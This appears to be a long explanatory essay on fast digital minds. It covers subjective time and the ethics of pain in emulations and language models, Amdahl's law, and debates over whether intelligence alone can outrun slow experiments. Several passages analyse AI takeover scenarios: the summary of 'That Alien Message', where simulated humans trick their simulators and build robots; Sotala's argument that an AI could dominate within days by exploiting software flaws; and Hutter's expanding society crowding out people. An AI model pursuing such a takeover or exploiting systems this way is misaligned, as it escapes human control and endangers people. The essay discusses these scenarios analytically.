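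The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defended Unification with a thought experiment in which surgeons swap two identical brains piece by piece across an operating table. Neither mind seems to move at any point, yet all the matter of each brain ends up on the other side. Zuboff inferred that there was only one mind all along. Bostrom replied that two streams of experience could continue throughout the operation.

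A harder problem for Duplication is to say when one experience becomes two. Bostrom imagined splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise and inserting insulation between the halves. He argued that adding the insulation changes the number of experiences, because the halves could then respond independently to different inputs. He concluded that if the insulation is incomplete or unreliable, there can be a fractional number of identical experiences.

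Counting every run as a separate experience doesn't settle how bad a fast run is. A computer that simulates an hour of pain in one second could repeat the simulation 3,600 times in an hour. The total would be 3,600 hours of pain if each run contains an hour of it, but one hour if each contains a second.

### What could make time feel longer?

Felt duration differs from judged duration, which is how long someone believes an experience lasted. Mogensen points out that a person who has six minutes of pain is no better off for believing it lasted five. In the experiments he cites, people's reports of how fast time seemed to pass were unrelated to their estimates of how long a tone lasted, for tones of up to half a minute, but the two were related for longer periods.

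People can report only that time feels faster or slower than usual. A hummingbird and a fast emulation would presumably both find their own pace normal. Mogensen therefore looks for what changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and asks whether its normal level could differ between kinds of mind.

The speed of thought is one thing that might determine how long an experience seems. In *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, Phillips (2013) suggests that people perceive duration partly by comparing it with their other mental activity. If thoughts speed up in an emergency, more of them fit into each second, which would explain why accidents seem to happen in slow motion. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour recalled that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, although it took a few seconds.

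Mogensen accepts that this may explain the feeling, but he denies that it makes pain worse. If two pains are equally intense and last equally long by the clock, he sees no reason why faster thoughts during one of them should matter in themselves. They could matter indirectly, for example by drawing attention to the pain and making it more intense.

This objection applies less directly to the emulation. In an accident, a person's thoughts speed up while the pain continues at its usual rate, but a faster computer speeds up everything, including the processes that produce the pain. Someone could agree with Mogensen about the accident and still think that the emulation experiences an hour of pain in a second.

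Another candidate is the rate at which the brain updates experience. Experience may consist of separate frames, as a film does, even though it seems continuous. In one experiment that Mogensen describes, people watched a stream of vertical lines with small sideways shifts. Two opposite shifts cancelled each other out if they occurred within 450 milliseconds. But when shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, even though the last two were closer together. This suggests that the brain combines information in separate windows. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme has proposed that each frame feels like one unit of time, so that an event feels longer if it fills more frames.

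If pain came in such units, more frames might mean more pain. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience also seems possible, and that such a mind would have no natural number of frames. If its uninterrupted experience counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. He considers two other reasons why a higher frame rate might make pain worse.

First, more frequent frames could reveal peaks that slower perception averages out. Suppose a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8, and badness rises with the square of intensity. The average badness is (4 + 64)/2 = 34 for someone who feels each level, but 5² = 25 for someone who feels only the average intensity of 5. This gives no reason to think a constant pain gets worse with more frames.

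The second is that there might be unnoticed gaps between moments of experience, which a higher frame rate would fill with additional pain. If each moment lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y* milliseconds, filling all the gaps multiplies the pain by at most

1 + *y*/*x*.

If moments of experience and the gaps between them are equally long, filling the gaps can at most double the pain. For pain to become a million times worse, people would have to be conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives. The calculation assumes that each moment keeps its length as the frame rate rises. A faster computer would shorten both the moments and the gaps, so pain would fill the same share of clock time. As Mogensen notes, this explanation also makes clock time the real measure, because the pain is worse only if it fills more of it.

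### Does a long experience have a length of its own?

The philosopher Geoffrey Lee doubts that a stream of experience has any felt length of its own. His draft paper *Subjective Duration* (2013) begins with the common-sense view he later questions. In his example, someone must choose between two one-hour periods of equally intense pain, and their brain will run twice as fast during one of them. Lee expects that most people would avoid the fast hour because it would feel like two hours.

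Lee then imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second event seems as long to Slowly as a two-second event seems to Quickly. If both feel a constant pain for five minutes, time drags more for Slowly, but at every moment the pain feels the same to both. In Lee's view, experience is a series of short episodes, and a longer stretch has no feel beyond that of its episodes, so the two pains are the same in themselves. The five minutes may still seem longer to Slowly in retrospect, which is the only remaining difference.

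The same reasoning applies to one person. Each moment in five minutes of constant pain can be paired with a moment in fifteen minutes of it, so Lee concludes that those pains don't differ in how they feel either. He regards this as a serious drawback of his view, because nearly every ethical theory needs a way to measure amounts of pain. Making someone remember a pain as short also seems a poor way to make it less bad. Lee accepts these consequences because he thinks his account of experience fits the evidence better.

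The strongest objection is to the premise that long experiences are just a series of short ones. The philosopher Barry Dainton holds that hearing a melody is a process whose parts include hearing each note. On this view, a long experience could have a felt length that its individual moments lack. Lee answers that the brain appears to gather information from different times into a single representation, and that illusions of duration can affect one sense without affecting another. For instance, an unexpected sound can seem longer than it is without making a light flickering at the same time seem slower.

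### Evidence from animals

Animals are one place to look for normal differences in experienced time, because some perceive and react far faster than people. Mogensen describes assassin flies, which can process an image and prepare an action in 6 to 9 milliseconds. Human light receptors need 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling to the brain.

Researchers often measure the speed of vision by the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. It is about 60 flashes per second for people, 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. If each distinguishable flash corresponded to a unit of experienced time, a flycatcher would experience about 2.4 times as much time per hour as a person.

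In *The Subjective Experience of Time* (2020), a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works partly on animal welfare, Jason Schukraft concludes that painful experiences in songbirds and honeybees probably cause more suffering per unit of clock time than comparable experiences in slower animals, all else equal. His conclusion assumes that experienced time differs between species and that welfare depends on it. Mogensen disputes the second assumption.

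Even if both are correct, flicker may be a poor way to measure the difference. In Rethink Priorities' *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?* (2020), Schukraft put the chance that flicker-fusion frequency roughly tracks experienced time, under ideal conditions, at about 40%. The few relevant experiments suggested that it does not track differences in how long people judge events to last. Some animals could also have evolved fast vision for other reasons, without any change in how time feels to them. Lee adds that human hearing distinguishes moments more finely than human vision, yet time does not seem to pass more slowly for what we hear than for what we see.

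More direct evidence is scarce. In *Research summary: the subjective experience of time*, Schukraft found only a handful of studies that tried to measure such differences directly in people, and none in animals.

### One hour of pain at three speeds

The emulated hour of pain shows how far apart these positions are. Lee describes a standard way to measure pain, which is to add up its intensity over time. If *i* is the intensity at each moment, the amount by clock time is

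∫ *i* d*t*.

To measure by subjective time, one multiplies the intensity by the speed-up factor *s*:

∫ *i s* d*t*.

When the run takes one second, *s* is 3,600, which exactly compensates for the shorter time. During a halt *s* is zero, so a halt adds nothing. The two measures give these amounts:

| Measure | Run in one second | Run in one hour | Run over a year, with halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective time | 1 hour of pain | 1 hour | 1 hour |
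| Clock time, if experience stops during halts | 1 second | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Clock time, if experience continues during halts | 1 second | 1 hour | 1 year |

The theories based on thoughts or frames imply that all three runs feel equally long, because each contains the same thoughts and frames. On Lee's view, too, the runs feel no different, and the emulation remembers all three in the same way. But his view doesn't give an amount of pain to put in the table.

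The halts are a problem for anyone who measures pain by clock time. Mogensen allows that human experience may hold its content until the next update, as a screen holds a picture. If a halted computer did the same, the emulation would suffer for a year, and the pain would be 8,760 times as bad as in the one-hour run. That is hard to believe, because the computer does nothing during the halts. If experience stops during the halts instead, the length of the run no longer measures how much pain it contains.

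The same problem arises when an engineer lowers a processor's clock speed. Signals still cross the circuits about as fast as before, but the processor waits longer before starting the next step. If those waits count as time in pain, the slower run contains more pain than the faster one. Otherwise, the two contain about the same amount. Measuring pain in seconds would therefore require knowing which physical events in a chip produce experience.

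Measuring by subjective time avoids this problem because the result is the same however engineers change the speed. That makes it the more workable measure for emulations, but the result is correct only if the computation determines the amount of experience. Any reason to doubt this is also a reason to doubt claims that a digital mind's suffering is thousands or millions of times worse because the mind runs faster.

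### Language models

A language model normally halts between messages. If a user takes a day to reply, the model does no processing for that conversation until the new message arrives, then continues from the text so far. If such a system had experiences, and they depended on its computation, the day's wait would add nothing to them. Bostrom and Shulman consider it an open question whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to any degree.

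Comparing a language model's experience with a person's is harder than comparing two runs of an emulation. An emulation repeats a human brain's activity, so an hour of that activity is a natural unit, but a language model's tokens provide no such unit. Mogensen raises a similar problem about comparing very different minds in general, and likens it to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

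We can still compare a model with itself at different speeds. If GPT-5.6 Sol had experiences and Bostrom and Shulman's principle were correct, an hour of continuous work in OpenAI's Ultrafast mode would contain up to 14 times as much experience as an hour at standard speed. If clock time were the right measure instead, the two hours could contain the same amount.

Asking a model how much time has passed would not show whether it feels time pass. It could read the answer from timestamps or estimate it from the length of the conversation. A correct answer would show that the model can judge duration, which is useful for meeting a deadline, but a clock can measure time without feeling it pass. Nor would a wrong answer show that the model feels nothing, since people also misjudge how long their own pains last.

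## What does a fast mind gain when the world around it stays slow?

A fast mind in a slow world has more time to think about each thing it observes, but it doesn't observe anything sooner. If a cell culture takes two weeks to grow, a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human waits about 38 subjective years for it, then gets the same result a human researcher would. Its advantage depends on how much of the work is thinking and on what it can do during the wait.

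### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, considers what happens if an agent, its environment, or both run faster. The agent observes and acts, and the environment responds.

If a mind and the world around it speed up by the same factor, their interaction doesn't change. For example, an emulation in a simulated room can't tell how fast the computer is running.

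Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. More happens between one thought and the next, so the agent has more information for each decision and less time to reflect on it. Hutter compares this to working with very slow colleagues who then speed up. You would get more done, and to you it would be the same as if you had slowed down. The extra information helps only up to a limit, because an agent with fixed compute can search through only so much of it.

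If the agent speeds up but its environment does not, it gets less information per thought but has more time to work out what that information means. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions, because reflection is a key part of intelligence. He suspects this improvement also has a limit, since the agent can do only so much with the little it knows. The fast agent decides more intelligently than before by the environment's clock, while by its own clock it reasons better but is less well informed.

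For some problems, extra thought doesn't help. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a player who thinks a million times faster than a perfect opponent will still only draw. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line to the end would take far too much computation, so a player with more time can keep improving. Hutter doubts that people are close to the upper limit of intelligence in the real world, but he can't rule it out. If they were, faster minds would differ from people mainly in speed, and people could record what those minds did and follow it in slow motion.

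### Would anyone notice an explosion?

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rapidly rises far above the human level. He describes a society of simulated people from the inside and from the outside to show that one need not cause the other.

If new hardware speeds up a whole simulated world evenly, its inhabitants might not notice unless they could see the outside world, which would seem to have slowed down. If the hardware is used to create more inhabitants instead, no individual becomes faster or much more intelligent. The society as a whole might produce more inventions per year, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

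Outside observers would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it. For a while they could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Later they might be able to measure only crude physical properties, such as heat. An advanced society would also have good reasons to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. In the extreme case, the observers would see only noise, while the inhabitants would experience nothing unusual. Hutter therefore concludes that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

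This conclusion depends on how the society uses its hardware. Hutter expects the minds to make better decisions if they speed up and their surroundings do not. It also doesn't imply that outsiders would be safe. If the society grew by turning more matter into computers, Hutter expects it to compete with people for resources and eventually leave them nowhere to flee.

### How much faster does the whole task become?

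Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a task. Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster. The thinking now takes *p*/*s* of the original time, and everything else still takes 1 − *p*. The whole task therefore becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, this can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

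| Share of the task that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If experiments take up half of a two-year laboratory project, researchers who think ten times faster still spend a year on experiments and finish in 1.1 years. If they think a thousand times faster, they finish in one year and about nine hours. At a million times faster, they finish in one year and 32 seconds, which saves less than nine hours compared with a thousand times.

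The same effect is visible in current AI products. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode writes tokens up to 14 times faster than the standard service, but when Cerebras timed it on GDP-Val, a benchmark of economically valuable office work, complete tasks ran only 5.6 times faster. If the comparison was with the standard service and the full factor of 14 applied, then

1/5.6 = (1 − *p*) + *p*/14,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.88. In a task that used to take an hour, the model would have spent about 53 minutes writing tokens, and the other seven minutes would have gone on everything else, such as opening files and running programs. With Ultrafast, the writing takes less than four minutes, but the rest still takes seven. Even infinitely fast writing would make the whole task only about 8.7 times faster.

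These figures are uncertain because Cerebras doesn't name the service tier it used as a baseline, and "up to 14 times" is a maximum. If the model wrote only ten times faster in the test, *p* would be 0.91 and the ceiling about 11. Cerebras also ran its own test of 2,500 difficult academic questions. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast finished in a little over 11 hours, while Claude Fable 5 took more than 78. These times can't be used to calculate *p* because the two models may write different amounts to answer the same question.

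Amdahl's law also affects the argument that AI could make computers improve without limit. Hutter quotes a version of the argument that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs as capable as human researchers take over the research. After two years, their own speed doubles, so the next doubling takes them only one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, after which speed would in theory be infinite.

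The argument requires every step in making a faster computer to speed up along with the researchers. But suppose that building factories and producing chips always takes six months of what is initially a two-year cycle. Successive doublings in computer speed would then take 24 months, 15, 10.5 and about 8, and never less than six. Speed would eventually double about every six months, but it would stay finite. Hutter expects the AIs to design machines that could shorten the factory stage too, though he thinks the laws of physics would probably prevent a literal infinity.

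### The case that the world sets the pace

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, invented the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued against it in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He criticises a scenario in which a new AI works out within hours how proteins fold, then emails laboratories to order custom-made proteins. Two days later, a courier delivers the ingredients of a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones. Kelly predicts that "not much" will happen the day after such an AI appears.

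Kelly argues that thinking about data is no substitute for having it. He says that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because researchers have to wait for processes inside cells. A computer can simulate a cell faster than real time, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells. Kelly expects AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, but he doesn't think the results would be immediate.

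Protein folding has since become a partial test of his view. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins so well that its creators won a Nobel Prize. It took over much of a task that had required slow laboratory work. But it learned from a large collection of structures that laboratories had measured over decades, which supports Kelly's point about data.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a more detailed account of the limits in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way a project may gain little from more intelligence if something else is scarce. He lists five such things:

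- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, hardware, people and even existing software take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some data does not exist yet. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are inherently unpredictable.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow things down.
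- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Chaotic systems seriously limit how far ahead a fast mind can predict, because small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Thinking a thousand times faster with the same instruments might not extend it at all.

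Amodei nevertheless thinks AI could speed up biology substantially. He imagines millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, directing experiments as well as analysing their results. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

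Amodei's estimate is compatible with the laboratory example, where faster thinking could at most double the speed. His estimate is for the number of discoveries per year, and the example concerns how long one project takes. A mind with a speed-up factor of 1,000 can do a year's thinking for one project in under nine hours, then work on other projects while it waits for that project's experiments. With enough laboratories, it could keep about a thousand projects going at once, though each would still take at least a year. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, major discoveries in biology are independent enough for researchers to pursue in parallel. A single long project, such as developing a cancer cure, may have a minimum duration that intelligence can't reduce.

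He also expects the slow world to restrict an AI heavily at first, but he thinks the AI would later find ways around many of the restrictions. For example, it might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help to improve the system of clinical trials.

### How far can a little data go?

Kelly's argument is weaker if scientists already have the data for many discoveries they haven't made. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) describes an extreme case, in which a more intelligent human race receives a message from another universe, one bit per second, through changes in the brightness of stars. The first picture is about 4.2 million bits long and takes a month and a half to arrive. The next comes ten years later. Scientists study each picture for years and work out much of the physics of the senders' universe from the first few.

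People eventually realise that they are living in a simulation on the senders' computer. They persuade the senders to give them access to their internet, take over some of their machines, and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny robots. All this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for humanity.

That is a speed-up factor of about 60 billion, far beyond the million-fold speed-ups in the early literature. At a factor of one million, three days would give humanity about 8,200 years. The people in the story also still need the slow world, because they learn from experiments the senders have already done and depend on the senders' laboratories until the robots are ready.

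Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that limited data restricts what anyone can learn, but he thinks the limit is very far above human performance. On average, one bit of evidence can at best halve the range of remaining possibilities, so 20 well-chosen bits can pick out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses. A single photograph contains millions of bits.

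The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal objected in 2023 that most of those bits contain no information about gravity. The first few frames would reveal a lot, including that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates, but later frames would mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed. Two falling apples even appear to contradict Newton's theory that all masses attract each other, because both fall straight down without seeming to move towards each other.

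Two apples attract each other, but far too weakly to see. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, with no other forces, each apple would move about 1.3 billionths of a metre, or roughly a dozen times the width of a hydrogen atom. The article gives a distance about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed a specially built balance, a 160-kilogram ball and an enclosure to keep out the wind. Evidence for general relativity required precise observations of Mercury and of starlight passing close to the sun.

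The article also includes a picture of an apple and one of grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics made without any theory of gravity. Anyone who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Yudkowsky can partly defend his claim, since he said only that the superintelligence would be considering the theory, perhaps without ranking it first. Thinking alone can produce a list of possible theories, but titotal is right that choosing between them takes observations whose results depend on which theory is true. A fast mind can invent many more theories than a person can, and most of them will make the same predictions about the apple.

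A real AI would start with far more than a webcam, as titotal acknowledges. It could read the scientific literature, which contains the results of many specially designed experiments. The history of science suggests that such records can hold unnoticed discoveries. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon but, as far as we know, never built one. Amodei observes that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. In such cases, a faster thinker could have saved decades. These examples don't show how common such cases are, because people remember the overlooked ideas that worked and rarely hear about the equally plausible ones that failed.

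Kaj Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites a large forecasting tournament in which the best forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. They had no special expertise on most of the questions, and they beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified information. Better reasoning can therefore partly make up for a lack of information. The best forecasters' method was slow and laborious, which suggests that a fast mind could apply it much more thoroughly. However, the tournament compared people who differed in skill rather than speed.

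Sotala also explains why some people with long experience never become very good at their jobs. Weather forecasters repeatedly make the same kind of prediction and soon find out whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst faces a different problem each time and may never learn the answer. Thinking faster doesn't supply those answers, so a fast mind that had to learn the analyst's job by doing it would have the same difficulty.

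### Getting answers from the world sooner

Critics of Kelly reply that a fast mind would not run experiments as people do. *Think Twice* suggests that it could choose better experiments, make them smaller and quicker, and run many at once. If this makes the experimental part of a project *e* times shorter, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*)/*e* + *p*/*s*).

In the two-year laboratory project, thinking a thousand times faster saved only a year. If the researchers also cut the time for experiments to a tenth, they would finish in about 37 days, or in four days if they cut it to a hundredth. At these speeds, finishing any sooner depends almost entirely on *e*. *Think Twice* suggests, without giving evidence for the figures, that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. That would make *e* equal to 100 if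 the experiments took equally long and ran one after another.

The benefit of running experiments in parallel is easier to assess. *Think Twice* describes an automated system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. This helps most when the experiments don't depend on each other. But even when experiments would normally have to wait for earlier results, a fast planner can use the machine to run them in parallel by preparing for every possible result in advance.

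Suppose a project needs 26 experiments in a row, each of which takes two weeks and gives a yes or no that determines the next one. One at a time, they take a year. To cover the first ten steps at once, the researchers need one experiment for the first step, two for the second, four for the third and so on, or 1,023 in total. The machine could run them all in two weeks, and the researchers would use only the relevant results. Three such batches would complete the project in six weeks. If each experiment had ten possible results instead of two, the machine could cover only four steps at a time, and the project would take 14 weeks.

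A mind with years of subjective time between batches of experiments can easily plan a thousand in order to use ten, which would be wasteful for people. Planning this way fails if a later experiment needs something that an earlier one produces, such as a particular strain of cells, or if nobody can list the possible results beforehand. It also doesn't shorten any single experiment, so a trial that follows patients for ten years still takes ten years, however many participants it has.

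Simulation could avoid the wait, but only if it runs faster than the process it imitates. This is much harder for a molecule than for a planet's orbit. Programs that simulate molecules atom by atom typically advance in steps of about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second, and each step depends on the one before. Simulating one second of a protein's motion therefore takes about 500 trillion steps. A computer that completed a million steps per second would need about 16 years.

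A fast mind would have to find simpler rules that predict the outcome without following every atom. *Think Twice* expects future computers to extract such rules from detailed simulations, and the mind could then use them at full speed. It agrees with Kelly that real experiments would still have to confirm the models. But once a rule has passed its tests, researchers can apply it to many new problems without repeating the tests. Engineers already calculate whether a bridge design will stand up before they build it.

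### When the environment is a computer

In mathematics and much of software development, the environment is itself a computer. A program can check a formal proof, and a programmer can test code by running it. Faster hardware can speed up both the thinking and the environment's response, as in Hutter's case where agent and environment accelerate together. People outside would see the whole process run faster.

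AlphaGo learned Go by studying human games and playing against itself, so it did not have to wait for human opponents. Sotala estimates that it trained for about a year in total before it beat Lee Sedol, who had been a professional player since 1995, and calls this roughly a twentyfold advantage in learning speed. A computer can simulate Go perfectly because the rules are exact, but it cannot simulate human behaviour that way. For social skills, Sotala suggests that an AI could test its predictions against the large record of conversations online. It would then know how people had responded to others, but not yet how they would respond to it.

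Even in software, a model can think faster while the other steps of a task take just as long. Ultrafast speeds up the model but not the programs it runs or the websites it visits. If it cuts the time a model needs to write some code from ten minutes to one, but the tests still take an hour, the programmer gets the result only nine minutes sooner.

OpenAI reports that when a system fails, its engineers use the service to read logs, compare possible causes and help prepare a repair while the failure is still developing. Speed is valuable because the evidence changes by the minute. The engineers still decide what to do, so the repair has to wait for their decision.

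The company also says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. It sees Ultrafast shortening this cycle to several rounds a day, but gives no measurements. A faster model can't shorten experiments that keep the computers busy all night, so the cycle can shrink only if much of the night goes to the model's own work or to waiting for the researchers to come back.

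Sotala argues that an AI could concentrate on the subjects it can master fastest, such as mathematics and software security, and might become powerful enough through those alone. He concludes that an AI could plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks. He bases this on finding no practical minimum for the time it would take, which is much weaker than evidence that it could happen so quickly. An AI could find weaknesses in software at the speed of its computers and use some of them just as quickly. But if its plan required new machines, it would have to wait for someone to build and deliver them.

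## Is one fast mind worth more than many slower ones, and what follows for AI research?

One fast mind can do everything that a group of slower copies with the same total throughput can do, because it can do their tasks one after another. It also finishes sooner whenever each step of the work depends on the result of the previous one.

But for the price of one fast copy, an operator can often run a group of slower copies that does more thinking in total. Which option is better value depends on how much of the work has to be done in sequence and how well the group can divide up the rest.

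### Problems that need their steps in order

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to explain the difference between parallel and serial problems. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in many of the blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on the others, so the solver needs a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

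In the theory of computation, a problem counts as parallel if a network of simple components can solve it in few successive steps without an enormous number of components. "Few" means that the number of steps grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. For an input of a million items, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so a parallel method might take about 20 steps, or 400 (20 squared). A problem is inherently serial if a computer can solve it in reasonable time, but only with far more successive steps than that.

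One example is a row of black and white cells that changes in rounds. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and its two neighbours' colours, so eight rules describe the whole system. Yet for one set of rules, known as Rule 110, there is probably no general way to find a cell's colour after a million rounds without working through the rounds in order. Nobody has proved that such inherently serial problems exist, but most computer scientists believe they do.

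Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning, decision-making and the simulation of physical systems all include problems of this kind, so AI will need more sequential as well as more parallel computation. But they accept that a problem can be serial in its hardest cases while most cases people meet have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer from a parallel method may be good enough.

A language model with 80 layers runs its input through a fixed sequence of 80 steps to produce one token, however hard the question is. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, removes this limit. The model reads back what it has written, so each token adds another pass through the layers. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the model has run 80,000 layers in sequence, and it can solve serial problems that it can't solve in a single pass.

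A chain of 10,000 tokens takes about three minutes at GPT-6 Astra's standard 54 tokens per second, and 13 seconds at 750 tokens per second. Running a hundred more copies of the model would not make the chain finish any sooner.

### One long chain of reasoning or many short ones?

Researchers can test how much sequential reasoning helps by giving a model a fixed number of tokens and comparing one long chain of reasoning with many shorter, independent attempts. They usually combine the attempts by taking the most common answer.

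Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, designed a puzzle in which one long chain of reasoning has an extreme advantage over many short ones. The model receives a shuffled list of links between numbered points, a starting point and two possible destinations, only one of which is reachable from the start. In the simplest version, the links form two separate paths, and each step of reasoning reveals the neighbours of one point. If the paths have length 100, a chain of 99 steps always finds the answer. A chain of 49 steps or fewer does no better than a coin toss, so taking a vote among such chains doesn't help.

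A harder version adds junctions where the model must choose between a short route and a long one. In the researchers' mathematical model, cutting the length of the chain by slightly more than a quarter can reduce near-certain success to little better than guessing. Voting across many attempts can make up for the cut, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions. In tests on a small purpose-trained model and a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, making up for a small cut in length also took many more attempts. The researchers chose the puzzle because it is sequential, so their results do not show how common such tasks are.

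On tasks closer to practical use, the results are mixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, on a task that took many turns. At each turn, the model either reasoned step by step or used the same number of tokens to give several immediate answers, which were put to a vote. The paper reports that voting improved reliability only slightly and came nowhere near the results of step-by-step reasoning. It also notes that voting has been highly competitive in mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

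Yet *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found a large advantage for sequential reasoning in mathematics too. It compared independent chains of reasoning with chains run one after another, in which the model could check and correct its earlier work. With compute matched, the sequential method scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons across five models and three benchmarks. The biggest gap came on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six successive chains and 30.0% with six parallel ones. The competition has only 30 problems, so these scores represent 23 and nine correct answers.

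*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) suggests the opposite. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, several independent lines of thought gave about 22% more accuracy than one method of extending a single line to fill the budget, and about 47% more than another method. Models forced to keep thinking after they are ready to answer can abandon a correct solution.

These two results are compatible, because reviewing a finished attempt is a better use of extra steps than prolonging it. The second result does not count against speed, because a model that writes ten times faster can make ten independent attempts in the time a slower model needs for one, and it can stop whenever more thought would make the answer worse. It can also produce a longer chain of reasoning in the same time, which slower models cannot do.

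### A forecast of copies and speed from 2023

In 2023, a machine-learning researcher tried to predict what language models would be like in 2030, and called the hypothetical system GPT2030. The forecast is useful because it estimates both the number of copies and their speed.

"What will GPT-2030 look like?" puts human thought at 380 words per minute, or about 500 tokens per minute, which was roughly GPT-4's speed at the time. Its central prediction was that GPT2030 would run five times faster than a person, with a likely range from half human speed to 20 times human speed.

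The forecaster estimated the number of copies from the amount of computation used in training. An organisation that has trained a model still owns the chips and can use them to run it. Running GPT-3 with as much computation as its training took could have produced about 3,400 years of human-speed thought. The forecaster expected 1.8 million years for GPT2030, after allowing for larger training runs and a shortage of data. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies would do that much work in 2.4 months.

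The forecaster also proposed that an operator could replace *k*³ copies with a single copy running *k*² times faster, which would cut total throughput by a factor of *k*. With *k* = 5, one copy that is 25 times faster replaces 125 copies. GPT2030 would then think 125 times faster than a person, but total throughput would fall to a fifth of the original.

By this rule, the 1.8 million copies would become 14,400, each able to do a year's work in three days. The published forecast gave 360,000, apparently by dividing the original number by 5 instead of 125. A workforce of 14,400 such researchers would still be extraordinary, but it is 25 times smaller than the forecast suggested.

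The prediction for speed has come true early. By the forecaster's measure, Astra at 54 tokens per second runs about 6.5 times faster than a person, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode runs up to 90 times faster. The number of copies is harder to check because developers do not publish how many instances of a model they could run at once.

The exchange rate implies that doubling the cost per token makes a model four times faster, which seems too optimistic for ordinary hardware. OpenAI's Fast mode doubles the price, but Vercel measured it at only about 1.6 times the standard speed. Anthropic charged six times the price for 2.5 times the speed. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, but Erdil's analysis explains that each further increase in speed costs more because adding chips doesn't remove the fixed delays in messages between them. Cerebras reached much higher speeds by changing the hardware.

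### Why a hundred researchers are not a hundred times as productive

Economists who study growth have their own version of the problem. In their models, the output of research often rises as

*L*^λ,

where *L* is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is a number between zero and one. When λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the output. People duplicate each other's work, they have to spend time coordinating, and some of them cannot begin until others have finished. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

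A researcher who thinks faster does not step on anyone's toes. If *N* researchers all work *s* times faster, and their experiments keep pace, their output per year is

*s* × *N*^λ

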